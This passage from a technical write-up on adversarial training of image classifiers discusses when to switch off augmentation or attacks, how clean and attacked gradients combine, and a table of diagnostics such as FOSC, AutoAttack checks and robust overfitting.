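Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, found that this can't be the whole explanation. They measured an augmentation's shift by its affinity, the change in a clean-trained model's accuracy when the validation images are augmented. Switching off augmentations with the same affinity helped by different amounts, and the best time to switch was not always near the end of training. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 50 points, but doing so for only the first third gave a better result than never doing it. They tried a range of switching points and kept the best, using test accuracy to choose it for ImageNet,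 which somewhat overstates the gains there.

None of these three studies measured accuracy under attack after the switch, so they don't show whether robustness survives a clean last phase, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. The target in the augmentation studies was the clean loss, so the last phase removed a bias. When the target is R_adv, a clean last phase introduces the largest bias available, c − r, and the convergence bounds give the most weight to the latest errors. The schedule of Wang, Ma and colleagues, which did improve robustness, went in the opposite direction, from weak attacks to strong ones. Anyone who wants to finish on clean data should save the model before the switch and measure accuracy under attack after each clean epoch.

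### What to measure

One can test for the effect of batch statistics before training starts by computing the gradient in two ways on the same images. The first is to compute the gradient of one mixed batch. The second is to compute the clean and attacked gradients in separate passes and add them with weights 1 − α and α. If the model has no batch normalisation, and dropout and other sources of randomness are switched off, the two results agree up to rounding error.

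Estimating the cosine, like estimating the gradient gap, requires two independent batches, because gradients from the same batch share noise. The inner product of the clean gradient from one batch and the attacked gradient from the other estimates ⟨c, a⟩. The inner product of the two clean gradients estimates ‖c‖², and that of the two attacked gradients estimates ‖a‖². For attack quality, FOSC takes little compute but can fail to detect that the attack has stopped at a poor local maximum, so it helps to rerun the attack occasionally with more steps and several starting points and see how much the loss rises. The clean and robust losses should come from held-out images kept separate from the final test set, since these losses also guide the choice of α and when to stop training.

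| Measurement | Warning sign | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-batch gradient minus the weighted sum of separate gradients | Clearly different from zero | Batch statistics couple the examples, and the loss is not R_α |
| Gradient gap ‖a − c‖ | α times the gap is as long as the clean gradient | Training has reached its error floor for the clean loss, and more steps won't help |
| Cosine between c and a | Close to −1 | No small step lowers both losses. This is normal at a minimum of R_α, and a fault only if one expected both to keep falling |
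| FOSC, and the loss after a longer attack | High FOSC, or a large rise in loss | The attack is too weak, which biases the gradient relative to R_adv and R_α |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack and at larger budgets | Far below PGD accuracy, or hardly falling as ε grows | The model hides useful gradients from PGD, or the test attack is broken |
| Robust loss on training and held-out images | The first falls while the second rises | Robust overfitting |
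| Held-out clean loss at several values of α | Lower at a larger α | Mixed statistics, unfinished training or too little data |
| Adversarial share and margins of the selected examples | Drift during training | Selection has changed the population or α |
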